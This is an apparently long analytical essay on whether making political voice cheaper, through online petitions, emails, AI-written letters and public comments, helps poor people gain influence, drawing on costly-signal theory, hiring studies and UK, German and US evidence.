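Self-interested people seem to have little reason to protest. One more marcher hardly affects the outcome, and people who stay home also get the new policy if the march succeeds, which economists call the free-rider problem. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann showed in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) that self-interested people can still have reason to march. In her model, each person knows something about how well the current policy works, and a political leader learns from the number who turn out.

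Some marchers, however, give the leader no information about whether the policy is bad. Some people with extreme views may march whatever they know, to push the leader their way, while others stay at home and hope that the leader decides in ignorance. People who are almost indifferent stay at home because marching isn't worth the effort. The remaining moderates care enough to march, but only if their own experience convinces them that the policy is bad. The leader therefore estimates how many people would have marched anyway, subtracts them from the turnout, and changes the policy if enough marchers are left.

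Suppose a council knows that about 200 committed campaigners will join any march about housing. If 230 people turn up, the council learns almost nothing. If 900 do, it learns that about 700 people who don't usually march think repairs are bad enough to give up a Saturday over.

Making it easier to march could make such a crowd either more or less informative. Some people who used to stay at home because marching was too much trouble would now take part, and the leader would learn from their experience. But more people with extreme views would march too, so the leader would have to subtract more of them and could get the number wrong.

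Lohmann (1995) pointed out in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* that officials can also learn from people who do nothing. When complaining took an evening, silence from a housing estate might have meant that tenants with damp walls were too exhausted to complain. If officials assume that anyone with a phone can now complain in a minute, they may take the same silence to mean that the walls are dry.

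### Why poor people's protests may count for more

LaGina Gause, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, applied the idea of costly signals to inequality. In *Costly Protest and Political Representation* (2022), a chapter of her book, she argues that groups with few resources can protest only when an issue matters a great deal to them, while groups with plenty can protest even when it doesn't. A protest by poor people is therefore better evidence of strong feeling. Legislators who want to be re-elected should take notice, because people who went to that much trouble may also vote on the issue.

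To test this, Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, compared protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties reported in the New York Times with roll-call votes in the 102nd to 104th Congresses (1991 to the start of 1997). For each protest, she found related House bills and recorded whether the representative of the district where the protest took place voted for what the protesters wanted.

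In Good Authority's *Black people have protested police killings for years* (2020), Gause reported that legislators were 32 per cent more likely to vote for the demands of low-income protesters than for those of more affluent ones. They were also 44 per cent more likely to support black protesters, and 39 per cent more likely to support Latino protesters, than white ones. The differences remained when she compared protests of equal size, disruptiveness and media attention. If legislators sided with affluent protesters half the time, a 32 per cent increase would mean siding with low-income protesters about two thirds of the time.

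The pattern also seems to hold for different kinds of legislators. In *The Limits of Costly Protest* (2022), another chapter of the book, Gause found that a legislator's party, race and risk of losing the next election changed the size of the advantage but rarely its direction.

There are two reasons to be careful with these large effects. First, Gause did not measure what protesters gave up. She assumed, plausibly, that protesting is a greater sacrifice for poor people than for affluent people, and for black, Latino and Asian Americans than for white Americans. Second, legislators may have had other reasons to side with those groups. For example, a district where poor people march for civil rights may already have a representative who agrees with them. Her statistical models account for public opinion, party and legislators' own preferences, which reduces this second problem but doesn't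 remove it.

The choice of protests could also exaggerate the effect. The New York Times reports only some of the country's protests, and a protest by poor people may have to be unusually striking to be covered. If so, Gause compared unusually striking protests by poor people with more ordinary ones by affluent people. Legislators may also respond differently when poor people want higher benefits or lower rents, because those demands cost taxpayers or landlords money and many civil rights bills do not.

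Even a favourable vote may not change policy. In *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, Gause told Steve Schmidt that after police murdered George Floyd in 2020, some legislators tried to change policing but ran into police unions and institutional rules.

Gause's findings and Martin Gilens's data, which showed little sign of the poor influencing policy, could both be right. Gilens used polls of the whole population, while Gause studied people who had protested. Legislators may take poor protesters seriously but seldom meet any, because few poor people have the means to protest. In that case, the extra weight legislators give to poor protesters helps poor people only on the rare issues they protest about.

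### Protest online and in person

If legislators respond to how hard it is to protest, online protest should carry less weight. Gause tested this with protests from 2012 reported by 20 newspapers in major US cities. Legislators were 10 per cent more likely to support in-person protests, such as marches and rallies, than online ones, such as petitions and social media posts. *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), Gause's book based on this research, also concludes that online protest is less effective.

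The 10 per cent gap between online and in-person protests is much smaller than the 32 per cent gap between low-income and affluent protesters. The 10 per cent figure may be an underestimate, since newspapers cover only exceptional online petitions. But it combines protesters of all incomes. To show that moving protest online takes away an advantage of the poor, a study would have to find that low-income protesters lose more from the move than affluent ones do.

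Easier communication can also help people organise protests that take time and effort. Gause doubted that so many people would have joined the abortion rights protests of 2022 if they couldn't have found out online where to go. Those who went still had to give up their time.

### What happens to the signal when the cost falls

A small model with invented numbers can separate what poor people lose when messages become easier to send from what they gain. Take 100 poor people and 100 rich people who might write to an official about a housing bill. How much each person cares is a number from 0 to 1, and in both groups every value is equally likely. Writing takes effort, measured on the same scale, and people write only if how much they care exceeds that effort.

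If the cost is c, a share 1 − c of the group writes. How much the writers care ranges from c to 1, so their average intensity is (1 + c)/2. Multiplying the two gives the total intensity that the group expresses, per member:

total expressed intensity = (1 − c) × (1 + c)/2 = (1 − c²)/2

At first, writing costs the poor 0.8 and the rich 0.2. Then a chatbot cuts the cost to 0.05 for everyone.

| Group | Cost of writing | Letters per 100 people | Average intensity of writers | Total expressed intensity per person |
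|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, before | 0.8 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Rich, before | 0.2 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor or rich, after | 0.05 | 95 | 0.525 | about 0.50 |

Before the chatbot, an official who knew that a letter came from a poor person could infer an intensity of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for a rich person's letter. Afterwards, the official infers 0.525 for both, so a poor person's letter no longer carries more weight than a rich person's. The poor person's letter has lost about 42 per cent of its weight, and the rich person's letter 12.5 per cent.

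Yet the total intensity of letters from the poor has risen from 0.18 to about 0.50, while the total from the rich has barely moved because most of them were writing already. Poor people therefore gain a great deal from cheap letters if officials add them all up, since their share of the total rises from 27 per cent to half.

Poor people lose influence if officials respond only to letters that suggest strong feeling. Suppose a busy councillor takes up a complaint only if the average strength of feeling among people who send such letters is at least 0.7. The councillor used to take up the 20 letters from poor people and none of the 80 from rich people. Now that a letter takes only a minute to type, people who care little might also write, so the councillor takes up none.

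Limited reading time alone does not reverse the gain. If the official reads ten letters at random, about five now come from poor people, up from two before the chatbot, so the poor gain attention even though each of their letters carries less weight. This happens because the model limits everyone to one letter and makes writing equally easy for both groups. If each rich writer sent five letters and each poor writer still sent one, the poor would send only 17 per cent of the letters, down from 20 per cent before the chatbot.

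Poor people fare worst if writing stays hard for them while officials believe it has become easy for everybody. For a tenant who doesn't know which office to contact, or who doesn't trust chatbots, the effort of writing may still be 0.8. Only the 20 poor people who care most would write, as before, but the official would now infer an intensity of 0.525 from each letter instead of 0.9.

This argument assumes that the official knew which letters came from poor people. Journalists and legislators can often see who is marching, but a letter may give only a name and an address. An official who could not tell the groups apart would have inferred the overall average of 0.66 from every letter. Poor people would then have had no advantage over the rich to lose, although each of their letters would still carry less weight than before.

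### Whether legislators add messages up

Legislators do not seem to add up organised messages, though that would help poor people most. John Cluverius, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell who once worked for a company that sold advocacy software, argued that the costs of organised lobbying by ordinary citizens had "flattened", so that sending 10,000 emails now costs about as much as sending 100. Older theories predicted that legislators would respond to a large volume of messages because it showed that constituents cared. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), Cluverius proposed that they would rely on trust instead, and tested this with a survey of state legislators. The volume of messages had no effect on their responses on more salient issues, and a larger volume made them respond less favourably on less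 salient ones.

Legislators' suspicion may explain the negative effect. In *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*, Cluverius told the Public Affairs Council that large volumes of messages can look like astroturfing. A sudden wave of emails is perhaps more suspicious if few people were discussing the subject beforehand. He also said that legislators want to know how a policy affects a person's own life and don't need constituents to explain the policy itself. Mass emails make those personal accounts harder to find.

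If legislators behave this way, the large rise in poor people's total expressed intensity would bring them little influence, and the loss of weight per message would matter more. But how legislators say they respond in a survey can differ from how they vote, and some may not like to admit that the number of messages sways them. Congressman Tom Suozzi's daily count of calls suggests that some offices pay attention to volume, at least on the phone. Cluverius studied campaigns that fill inboxes with form letters and duplicates, so his results may not apply when thousands of people each write about their own home.

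If officials judge messages by who sent them instead of by how hard they were to send, poor people's influence will depend on whom officials trust. Offices that turn to groups they already know will disadvantage a tenant who belongs to none. If they look for personal experience instead, the tenant with mould can tell them something a trade association cannot. But chatbots can invent such experiences too, and senders have faked comments on American regulations under real people's names, which gives officials some reason to doubt a stranger's story.

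### Evidence from job applications

The clearest evidence that AI can ruin a written signal comes from hiring. Employers, like officials, have to judge strangers by what they write, often quickly. Employers on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring people for one-off tasks, receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Anaïs Galdin told Dartmouth Tuck for *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Each consists of a price and a short written proposal.

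Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on the site. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before AI writing tools became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and applicants who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After the tools spread, employers would pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work.

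Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data that predated the tools and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Other visible details, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Average wages fell by 5 per cent as workers competed more on price. Workers as a whole were 4 per cent worse off, even counting the effort they saved on writing proposals. Employers came out slightly ahead because lower wages more than made up for worse hires.

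These losses come from a simulation. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines what happened on the same site in 2023, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. That April, the site gave subscribers to some of its paid plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52 per cent. The researchers found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they studied only the first five months and consider this result preliminary.

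Two of their other findings bear on poor people's letters to officials. The link between tailoring and replies weakened even for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters those were. This resembles the case in the model where poor people still make the effort but get less credit for it. Employers also began to rely more on applicants' past work on the site. The correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22 per cent, which may favour established workers over newcomers. If officials likewise turn to people and groups they already know, a tenant writing for the first time may be at the same disadvantage.

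### Why politics may differ from hiring

On Freelancer.com, the most able workers found it easiest to write tailored proposals, so employers who favored those proposals favored skill. In Gause's theory, by contrast, poor people's protests influence officials because protesting is hard for poor people. A letter to an MP resembles both the proposal and the protest. It shows that the writer took trouble, but a polished letter also shows education, which poor people on average have less of. If officials used to take polished letters more seriously, poor people could gain when AI makes everyone's letters polished.

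Giving job applicants access to AI could either increase or decrease employers' mistakes in choosing among them, according to the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026). Mistakes could fall if, for example, some of the best applicants write badly and AI keeps employers from rejecting them for it. A councillor might likewise give a serious complaint more weight if AI has corrected its spelling.

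Better letters do not always bring better results, though. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters that people had written themselves more highly. If officials react similarly, they may look past fluent paragraphs for details that only the tenant could supply, such as the date the landlord's surveyor failed to turn up.

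Officials also get less feedback than employers. An employer who hires a bad programmer soon finds out, but an MP rarely learns how much a constituent cared. Some offices may therefore keep assuming that a well-written letter took effort when it didn't, while others become suspicious of every well-written letter.

Finally, an employer on the site chooses from written applications, but a constituent can still send a signal that takes more effort than writing. A tenant can meet the MP in person, which may count for more now that emails are so easy to send. But that again means taking an afternoon off work, which is harder to afford on a low income.

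### What divides the three views

The equalising view, the view that scarce attention cancels the gain, and the view that cheapness destroys a signal disagree mainly on five questions.

1. Who takes up cheap channels? The equalising view needs poor people's share of the messages to rise, and the scarce-attention view is strongest if it falls. Poor people could lose the signal value of their messages in either case.
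2. Does volume move decisions? If officials add messages up, poor people can gain from sending more even when each message reveals less. If officials ignore volume or distrust it, most of that gain disappears.
3. Can officials tell fake messages from real ones? If they can, a real complaint keeps some of its value however cheap it was to send. If they can't, they may discount all messages from people they don't know, which hurts those without an organisation to vouch for them.
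4. Does better writing help? Supporters of the equalising view expect AI to give poor people a skill that richer people already have. But if all letters become equally fluent, officials may stop taking fluency into account, and the benefit to poor people would then depend on how much clumsy writing used to count against them.
5. How do officials ration their attention? Putting the most urgent problems first probably favours poor people, and relying on familiar groups probably does not. If officials respond only to messages that were hard to send, poor people are better off when the effort is visible, but they still have to make it.

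## E-petitions and letters to representatives: who uses them and what they achieve

If making participation cheaper and easier brings poor people into politics, online petitions are a good place to look for them. Signing one is free, takes about a minute and requires almost no writing. Some parliaments have offered them for about twenty years. Emailing a representative is also free but takes more writing skill.

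### Who petitions the German parliament

Germans could petition the Bundestag by post long before it added a website in 2005 where people can publish, sign and discuss petitions. *Broadening Participation Through E‐Petitions* (Lindner and Riehm, 2011) compares users of the two channels, based on a 2007 survey of 571 traditional petitioners and 350 online ones. Both groups were more politically active than average. The online petitioners were younger, but they were mostly men and had more formal education than the traditional petitioners. Lindner and Riehm concluded that e-petitions seemed to amplify existing inequalities, because they mainly attracted politically active people of high socioeconomic status.

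"Amplify" may be too strong, because Lindner and Riehm wrote in an earlier conference version of the paper that well-educated people dominated both groups to the same degree. In both versions, the website had not narrowed the gap.

Online submission had not brought in many new petitioners either. *Electronic Petitioning and Modernisation of Petitioning Systems in Europe* (Riehm, Böhle and Lindner, 2011) reports that the share of petitions submitted electronically doubled from 17 per cent in 2006 to 34 per cent in 2010, but the internet produced no visible growth in the total. People who would have posted a petition were submitting it online instead. *Petitioning the German Bundestag* (Escher and Riehm, 2017) compared hundreds of paper and online petitioners with a representative sample of the population, and again found that online petitions attracted younger people without making participation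 more equal.

The most recent German figures come from *Awareness and use of petitions to the German Bundestag*, a project run in 2019 and 2020 by TAB, the parliament's technology assessment office. Users of the petition website were more often male and middle-aged, and most had higher educational qualifications. People who petitioned by post were mainly older. Most no longer had a job, and more than a third were disabled. Retired people are not necessarily poor, but the postal petitioners probably included more people who depended on a pension or benefits. If so, petitioning by post reached people whom the website missed, even though it takes more effort.

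TAB also found that 30 per cent of the population did not know they had a right to petition, so making petitions easier to submit would not help them. People with fewer qualifications were less likely to know about the right.

These surveys mostly describe people who submit petitions or use the parliament's website, and people who only sign may be more varied. A quarter of the population had supported a petition to the Bundestag, usually by adding their name to a signature list. Collecting signatures in person can reach people who would never visit the website.

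### People who seldom petition

The UK Parliament's petitions site, which opened in 2015, is much busier. The University of Lincoln (2021) reported almost 23 million unique signatures between 2015 and 2019, equal to about a third of the population. Some people will have signed from more than one email address, but with numbers this large, many people on low incomes must have signed a petition.

Nobody knows how many of the site's users are poor, because it does not collect data on income. *Between Everyday Politics and Political Elites* (Matthews, 2022) reviewed earlier research on parliamentary e-petitions and found that petitioners tend to be educated, affluent and already active in politics. Much of that research is the German work described above, so the review is not independent confirmation of it.

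The University of Leeds' *Breaking barriers to engagement with parliaments* describes a project in which its researchers Cristina Leston-Bandeira and Blagovesta Tacheva studied why some people don't petition parliaments. They worked with community organisations in Leeds and across Wales to reach "seldom-heard groups", held six focus groups with petitioners and non-petitioners, and did 18 interviews with parliamentary officials and staff of community organisations. The barriers they identified were poor communication, procedures that were not designed from a citizen's point of view, and a lack of information about what petitioning is for. They recommended clearer language and visuals, more education about petitions, and work with organisations that people already know.

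None of these barriers is the price of signing, because signing was already free. Six focus groups cannot show how common each barrier is, and seldom-heard groups are not always poor. But the findings are consistent with the Ugandan experiments, in which far more people texted their MP after a personal invitation than after a radio advertisement. Parliament's Petitions Committee seems to recognise these barriers. It held its only tenth-anniversary event outside Westminster in Leeds, to encourage community organisations to help people petition, according to the University of Leeds' *The parliamentary research behind a 10th anniversary petitioning event*.

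The demands in petitions also depend on who starts them. *Postmaterialist Particularism*, a study of American online petitions about policy, found some of the same biases in them as in other channels. Petitioners favoured "particularistic" policies, whose benefits go to a narrow group. The biases appeared even though a petition needs no money, whereas lobbying and political donations favour groups that have it.

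### Who writes to representatives

The evidence on letters is less one-sided. mySociety's *Assessing success in Civic Tech* (2019) reports that 17 per cent of people in the British Election Study, a national survey, said in 2015 that they had contacted a politician or official in the past year. Older and better-educated people were more likely to have done so, but income made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for age and education. This fits the resource model's emphasis on civic skills. Poor people may still write less often than rich people, because they have less education on average.

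The charity's site, WriteToThem, records where messages come from. Over roughly its first decade, 45 per cent of messages to MPs came from the more deprived half of areas, including 7 per cent from the most deprived tenth. For messages to local councillors, the more deprived half's share was 54 per cent. Writing to an MP uses the same form and takes the same effort as writing to a councillor, so effort cannot explain the difference.

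How evenly messages are spread across areas probably depends on what people write about. In the 5,400 messages from 2025 that mySociety analysed, casework was spread more evenly than campaigning. Casework was mainly about housing, local services, health and anti-social behaviour, many of which councillors deal with. Campaigning messages made up most of the mail MPs received through mySociety's site, and were mostly about issues such as Gaza, climate policy and digital ID.

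Casework can be spread evenly across areas even when access to help is unequal. Suppose two areas with equal populations each send 50 messages about bad housing, but one has 500 damp homes and the other has 100. A household with damp in the first area is then only a fifth as likely to have asked for help. mySociety thinks its casework messages probably still underrepresent the most deprived groups.

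There are several other reasons for caution about these figures:

- **Coverage.** WriteToThem carried about 1.6 per cent of Britons' contacts with politicians and officials in 2015, by mySociety's estimate. The average MP received 94 emails through it in 2018, and most MPs would have received more than that by other routes in a week.
- **Missing campaigns.** The site blocks identical copy-and-paste emails, as WriteToThem's *Successes and impact* explains. Campaigns that use form letters have to go elsewhere, so MPs' inboxes probably contain a larger share of campaigning than the site's data suggest.
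- **Sampling.** mySociety surveyed users about their messages and sorted the answers with machine learning, including a language model. It does not know whether the 5,400 messages are typical.

WriteToThem seems to bring in some people who have not written to a representative before. In mySociety's surveys, 47 per cent of users in the most deprived tenth of areas were writing to one for the first time, compared with 38 per cent in the least deprived tenth. But mySociety doubted that making the site even easier to use would correct the imbalance in MPs' mail. It thought the change would probably attract new users from groups that already wrote a lot as well as from underrepresented groups, in which case poor people's share of the messages would not rise.

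Some people rely on others to write to their representatives for them. mySociety's *Proxy use of WriteToThem* reports that 5 per cent of the site's users were writing on another person's behalf. Of these, two fifths were writing for relatives and 8 per cent were service providers writing for clients. The people they write for may not be confident in English or may find the internet hard to use, and a website that is simple for most people does not remove those obstacles.

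WriteToThem's data on what messages achieve is mostly about replies. In 2014, 55 per cent of people who wrote to an MP through the site and answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later had received a response. For councillors the figure was 53 per cent. In the 2025 data, first-time users were more likely than others to get a response, and also more likely to have sent casework. Lilly found that MPs' offices generally put urgent casework first as their mail grows, so the subject of the messages may explain the difference. The surveys did not establish how many of those replies led to a practical result, such as a repaired wall or a corrected benefit payment.

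### How few petitions reach a threshold

*Parliamentary petitions and public engagement* (Leston-Bandeira, 2019) counts how many petitions on the UK Parliament's site reached the thresholds for a government reply and a possible debate during the site's first parliament, from July 2015 to 2017.

| Stage | Petitions | Share of all submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 31,731 | 100% |
| Accepted | 10,950 | 34.5% |
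| Reached 10,000 signatures and got a reply | 487 | 1.5% |
| Reached 100,000 signatures | 66 | 0.21% |
| Reached 100,000 signatures and got a debate | 50 | 0.16% |

Staff rejected almost two thirds of petitions before anyone beyond the first few supporters could sign. Many of these duplicated an open petition, did not contain a clear request, or concerned something outside the responsibility of government and Parliament. The site is easy to use, but people still need some knowledge of politics to follow its rules. For example, staff will reject a tenant's petition asking Parliament to make a landlord repair a wall, because Parliament is not responsible for individual repairs.

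Among accepted petitions, 4.4 per cent reached 10,000 signatures and 0.6 per cent reached 100,000. Both shares were higher than on the government's previous site, where 1 per cent of petitions reached 10,000 and 0.1 per cent reached 100,000, according to figures from Yasseri, Hale and Margetts that Leston-Bandeira cites.

Signatures are just as concentrated in Germany. Riehm and colleagues reported that 85 per cent of the roughly 2,100 petitions the Bundestag published between 2005 and 2010 got fewer than 1,000 signatures, while nine petitions got more than 50,000 within the time limit. *On the Use of the E-Petition Platform of the German Bundestag* (Schmidt and Johnsen, 2014) also found a very uneven distribution across 2,653 petitions from 2008 to 2013.

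One cause is that signatures attract more signatures. The UK site displays popular petitions more prominently, so visitors never see most of the others. Hindman found a similar concentration among early political blogs.

An existing audience helps a petitioner gather signatures. In March 2017 Katie Price, a British television personality, started a petition to make online abuse a specific crime. According to the *Online appendix* to Matthews's article, it passed 10,000 signatures the day after publication and 100,000 a day later. The Petitions Committee later held a major inquiry into online abuse of disabled people. A tenant with the same idea but no following would have started with five supporters and had to share the link without a ready audience.

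Fixed thresholds also make things harder for small groups, however badly a decision affects them. Suppose a change to the benefit rules costs each of 100,000 people £1,000 a year. If one in ten of them signed a petition against it, a remarkable share, they would get a written reply but no debate. To get a debate, they would need 90,000 more signatures from people the change did not affect. Each signature counts equally, whether the signer stands to lose their rent money or just clicked a friend's link.

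However, counting signatures nationally can help people who share a problem but live far apart. An MP with 20 affected constituents may not notice a pattern, but 20 in each of 650 constituencies makes 13,000 people, enough for a reply if they all sign. Leston-Bandeira argues that e-petitions bring these scattered problems to MPs' notice.

### Whether MPs act on their constituents' signatures

Signatures seem to affect what MPs say. *Online Activism and Dyadic Representation* (Blumenau, 2021) used data from the UK site to compare MPs' speeches with support for petitions in their constituencies. MPs were more likely to speak in favour of a petition in a debate when more of their constituents had signed it, although party discipline limited how far they went.

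This is some of the best evidence that the number of messages matters to politicians, and it contrasts with Cluverius's finding that volume does not persuade American state legislators. Petition signatures may be more credible than form emails because the site checks them by email and shows how many come from each constituency. But where many people sign a petition, many probably care about the subject, and a good local MP may already know that, so it is hard to separate the effect of the signatures from that of the opinion behind them.

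Giving a speech also commits an MP to little. Debates on e-petitions usually take place in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber. An MP can speak there in support of a petition that 2,000 constituents signed and still vote with the party when a bill comes up. If better-off people sign more petitions, MPs who respond to signatures will respond more to them than to poorer people.

Matthews, in *The value of 'between-election' political participation*, found a good deal of apathy and occasional hostility towards e-petitions among MPs. Some worried that petitions amplify the people who are already loudest.

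Personal contact with an MP can matter as well as the number of signatures. In *E-petitioning Parliament*, Martin interviewed people who had started animal welfare petitions and MPs who supported them, and found that these relationships gave petitioners benefits that meeting the formal thresholds did not. A campaigner who already knows how to approach an MP has an advantage over someone who has only filled in the web form.

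### From a dismissive reply to £45 million

Leston-Bandeira considers a 2015 petition for more brain tumour research the clearest case of a UK e-petition changing policy. The case shows how many steps a successful petition can need after people sign it.

The government's first reply, in September 2015, was generic and technical and greatly disappointed the petitioners. The petition then had just over 10,000 signatures, far short of the number needed for a debate. But the Petitions Committee, set up only that summer, chose it for its first inquiry, took evidence from patients' families and experts, and published a report.

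MPs debated the petition in April 2016, after it had passed 100,000 signatures. The minister, George Freeman, now accepted that the government needed to do more, and announced a working group of officials, charities and a representative of the petitioners. The group reported in February 2018 and acknowledged the petition's contribution. The same month, the government announced £45 million for brain tumour research, including £25 million from the charity Cancer Research UK. A year later, the health secretary said the petition process had "made a difference to the amount of attention" the issue got in government.

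The petition probably led to the working group, because the minister announced the group in the debate on the petition, seven months after dismissing the request. It is less clear that the petition led to the funding. Charities had campaigned on brain tumours for years. In January 2018 Tessa Jowell, a former cabinet minister with brain cancer, also made a widely reported speech in the House of Lords asking for better treatment, and the funding followed within weeks. The petition may have made the government more open to providing the money, and her speech may then have made the decision urgent.

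The committee's attention probably mattered more than the number of signatures. The committee started the inquiry when the petition had about as many signatures as hundreds of others, and it kept writing to ministers after the debate. It completed only two full inquiries into petitions during the 2015–17 parliament. Making petitions easier to sign cannot increase the number of inquiries the committee can complete, and if many more petitions became popular, it would have to pass over more of them.

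### Petitions about work, pensions and food

Brain tumours affect people of all incomes, so petitions about wages, benefits and housing are a more direct test of whether poor people gain. Those petitions have fewer documented results.

The committee's other full inquiry concerned a petition to make it illegal for employers to require women to wear high heels. The inquiry found that dress codes were mainly a problem for women in insecure work, and that the law did not fully protect them, partly because the fee for taking an employer to a tribunal discouraged them from bringing claims. The minister called the evidence "invaluable" and promised several actions, but the government did not introduce the ban. The tribunal fees ended in July 2017 because the trade union Unison challenged them in court and the Supreme Court ruled them unlawful.

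One petition asked for fairer transitional arrangements for women born in the 1950s, whose state pension age had risen. A leader of the campaign, Women Against State Pension Inequality, said at an event in Parliament that the petition "was the catalyst that allowed us to find each other". In October 2016, MPs presented 198 similar paper petitions for the campaign in a single sitting. Leston-Bandeira treats the original petition as a campaigning success but does not count it among those that influenced policy.

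The best-known British petition on poverty came from the footballer Marcus Rashford in October 2020. It asked the government to offer free school meals to more children, provide food during the school holidays, and increase the value of food vouchers for young families. More than a million people signed. The government at first refused, and on 21 October the House of Commons voted by 322 to 261 against extending free meals into the holidays. On 8 November, ministers announced that they would give councils £170 million to help poor families through the winter, expand holiday food programmes, and increase the value of the vouchers, but they did not extend free school meals to more children.

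Poor families gained from that decision, but the petition was only one of several pressures on the government. Rashford had already won a similar reversal in June without a parliamentary petition. A government-commissioned review of food policy had recommended the same three measures. Labour forced the Commons vote, councils and cafés embarrassed ministers by offering free meals during the half-term holiday, and the pandemic had made hunger more visible. Most people who gather a million signatures would not have Rashford's fame, and nobody knows how many of the signatories were poor.

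### Getting on the agenda and getting a decision

Petitioners can get an issue onto the political agenda without getting what they asked for, as happened with the high heels and pensions petitions. In its guide for parliaments, International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, counts changes in the law, wider public discussion and effects on petitioners as different kinds of impact. Wider discussion can lead to influence later, but it is not influence in itself.

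The UK system is much better at getting issues discussed. The government replied to all 487 petitions that qualified, partly because committee staff chased late departments. Leston-Bandeira found at least three petitions that arguably affected policy, on brain tumours, meningitis B vaccination and a tax on sugary drinks. Even these successes were partial or shared. The meningitis petitioners wanted the vaccine for all children but got an awareness campaign and a review of how the government judges whether vaccines are worth the money. The sugar tax became law after ministers said they had "no plans" for one, but the Petitions Committee itself wrote that the petition was only part of the campaign that led to it.

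Three is probably an undercount, since she concentrated on the largest petitions and tracing a decision to its causes takes time. But even if 30 petitions had changed policy, they would be fewer than one in 300 of those the site accepted.

Petitioners who are heard but don't get what they asked for can come away pleased or discouraged. Every petitioner whom Leston-Bandeira interviewed was surprised that the committee had contacted them, and several came away with more trust in Parliament or a better understanding of it. But one, unhappy with a poor debate, thought the petition had set the cause back and spoke of "defeatism" among its supporters. In Germany, only about a third of petitioners were satisfied with how the Bundestag had handled their petition, though Riehm and colleagues found that well over half would petition again. If poor people start with less confidence that anyone will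 listen, a disappointing first attempt may discourage them more, but the interviews and surveys did not test this.

None of these studies compares the decisions that rich and poor petitioners obtained. Escher and Riehm come closest. They examined each step of the German process and found that the Bundestag's petitions committee did not favour particular groups of petitioners. But if better-off people petition more, equal treatment still gives them more successes. In 2009, the committee recorded that 7.6 per cent of the petitions it closed had ended with the request satisfied. At that rate, if 900 better-off people and 100 poor people petitioned, about 68 better-off people and eight poor people would get what they wanted.

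Escher and Riehm also found that people who petitioned on paper had a better chance of making their voice count than people who petitioned online. Officials may take a posted petition more seriously because it takes more effort to send, as the costly-signal argument would predict. A simpler explanation is that the two groups ask for different things. A petition by post is often about the sender's own case, such as a pension office's mistake, which a committee can get corrected. The Bundestag's website publishes petitions on matters of general interest, which often require a change in the law. A person with little money and an urgent problem may gain more from a request that one official can grant than from 50,000 signatures on a request that needs a majority in parliament.

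## Whether floods of public comments change regulations

An American agency that proposes a regulation can lose in court if it ignores a serious objection from the public, a risk a British minister doesn't face when answering an e-petition. Commenting online is free and takes a few minutes. If cheaper political voice gives poor people influence anywhere, this notice-and-comment process is a promising place to look for it.

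### A few proposals draw most of the comments

Many federal agencies collect comments through Regulations.gov, a website that opened in 2003. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted the comments agencies had published there on proposed rules.

| Period | Published comments per year, on average |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | about 1.52 million |

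The earliest figures are rough because agencies joined the site gradually. But the growth did not come from agencies proposing more rules, and it was already steep before AI chatbots appeared in late 2022.

Comments are spread very unevenly across proposals. Marcum and Paine's data cover 19.77 million comments on 62,432 rulemakings, an average of about 317 each, but a few proposals attract huge organised responses and most get far fewer than the average. Proposals with thousands of comments used to be rare but are becoming more common.

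Reported comment counts can be misleading. In 2026, reporters wrote that 500,000 people had commented on a proposal about federal grants, but Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, put the true number at about 164,000. Regulations.gov had asked anyone who attached a file how many people the comment represented, and added the answer to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on another proposal, its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

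### Why agencies do not treat comments as votes

Levin (2025) explains that the Supreme Court has described responding to comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that duty concerns the content of comments, not their number. One reason for ignoring the number is that an agency carries out laws that Congress has already passed. If the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a pollution limit that protects health, the number of letters it receives doesn't affect how much soot damages a child's lungs. Commenters are also self-selected, so the majority view among them may not be the majority view of the public.

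Agencies often give this legal reason themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, faced several comment campaigns about one of its rules. It wrote that a rough count of the comments might show how interested the public was, but that it had to decide on "the facts and the law".

Nina Mendelson, a law professor, has long argued that agencies should take large numbers of comments more seriously as expressions of what the public wants. She made the case again in *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, published in The Regulatory Review. Facts alone often can't settle what a rule should say. For example, an agency deciding who qualifies for a benefit has to judge how much hardship is acceptable to save a given amount of money, and experts have no special authority on that.

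There is also often no opinion poll on a regulation. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord suggests that a comment campaign can then work like a petition, by showing officials how many people care enough to respond. For example, in the early 2000s the Federal Trade Commission proposed a register for people who did not want calls from telemarketers. Officials expected the industry's powerful allies in Congress to block the rule. Thousands of people wrote in support, many encouraged by consumer groups. Congress passed a law backing the register the following year, and officials later told Judge-Lord that the response had "scared off" the industry's allies.

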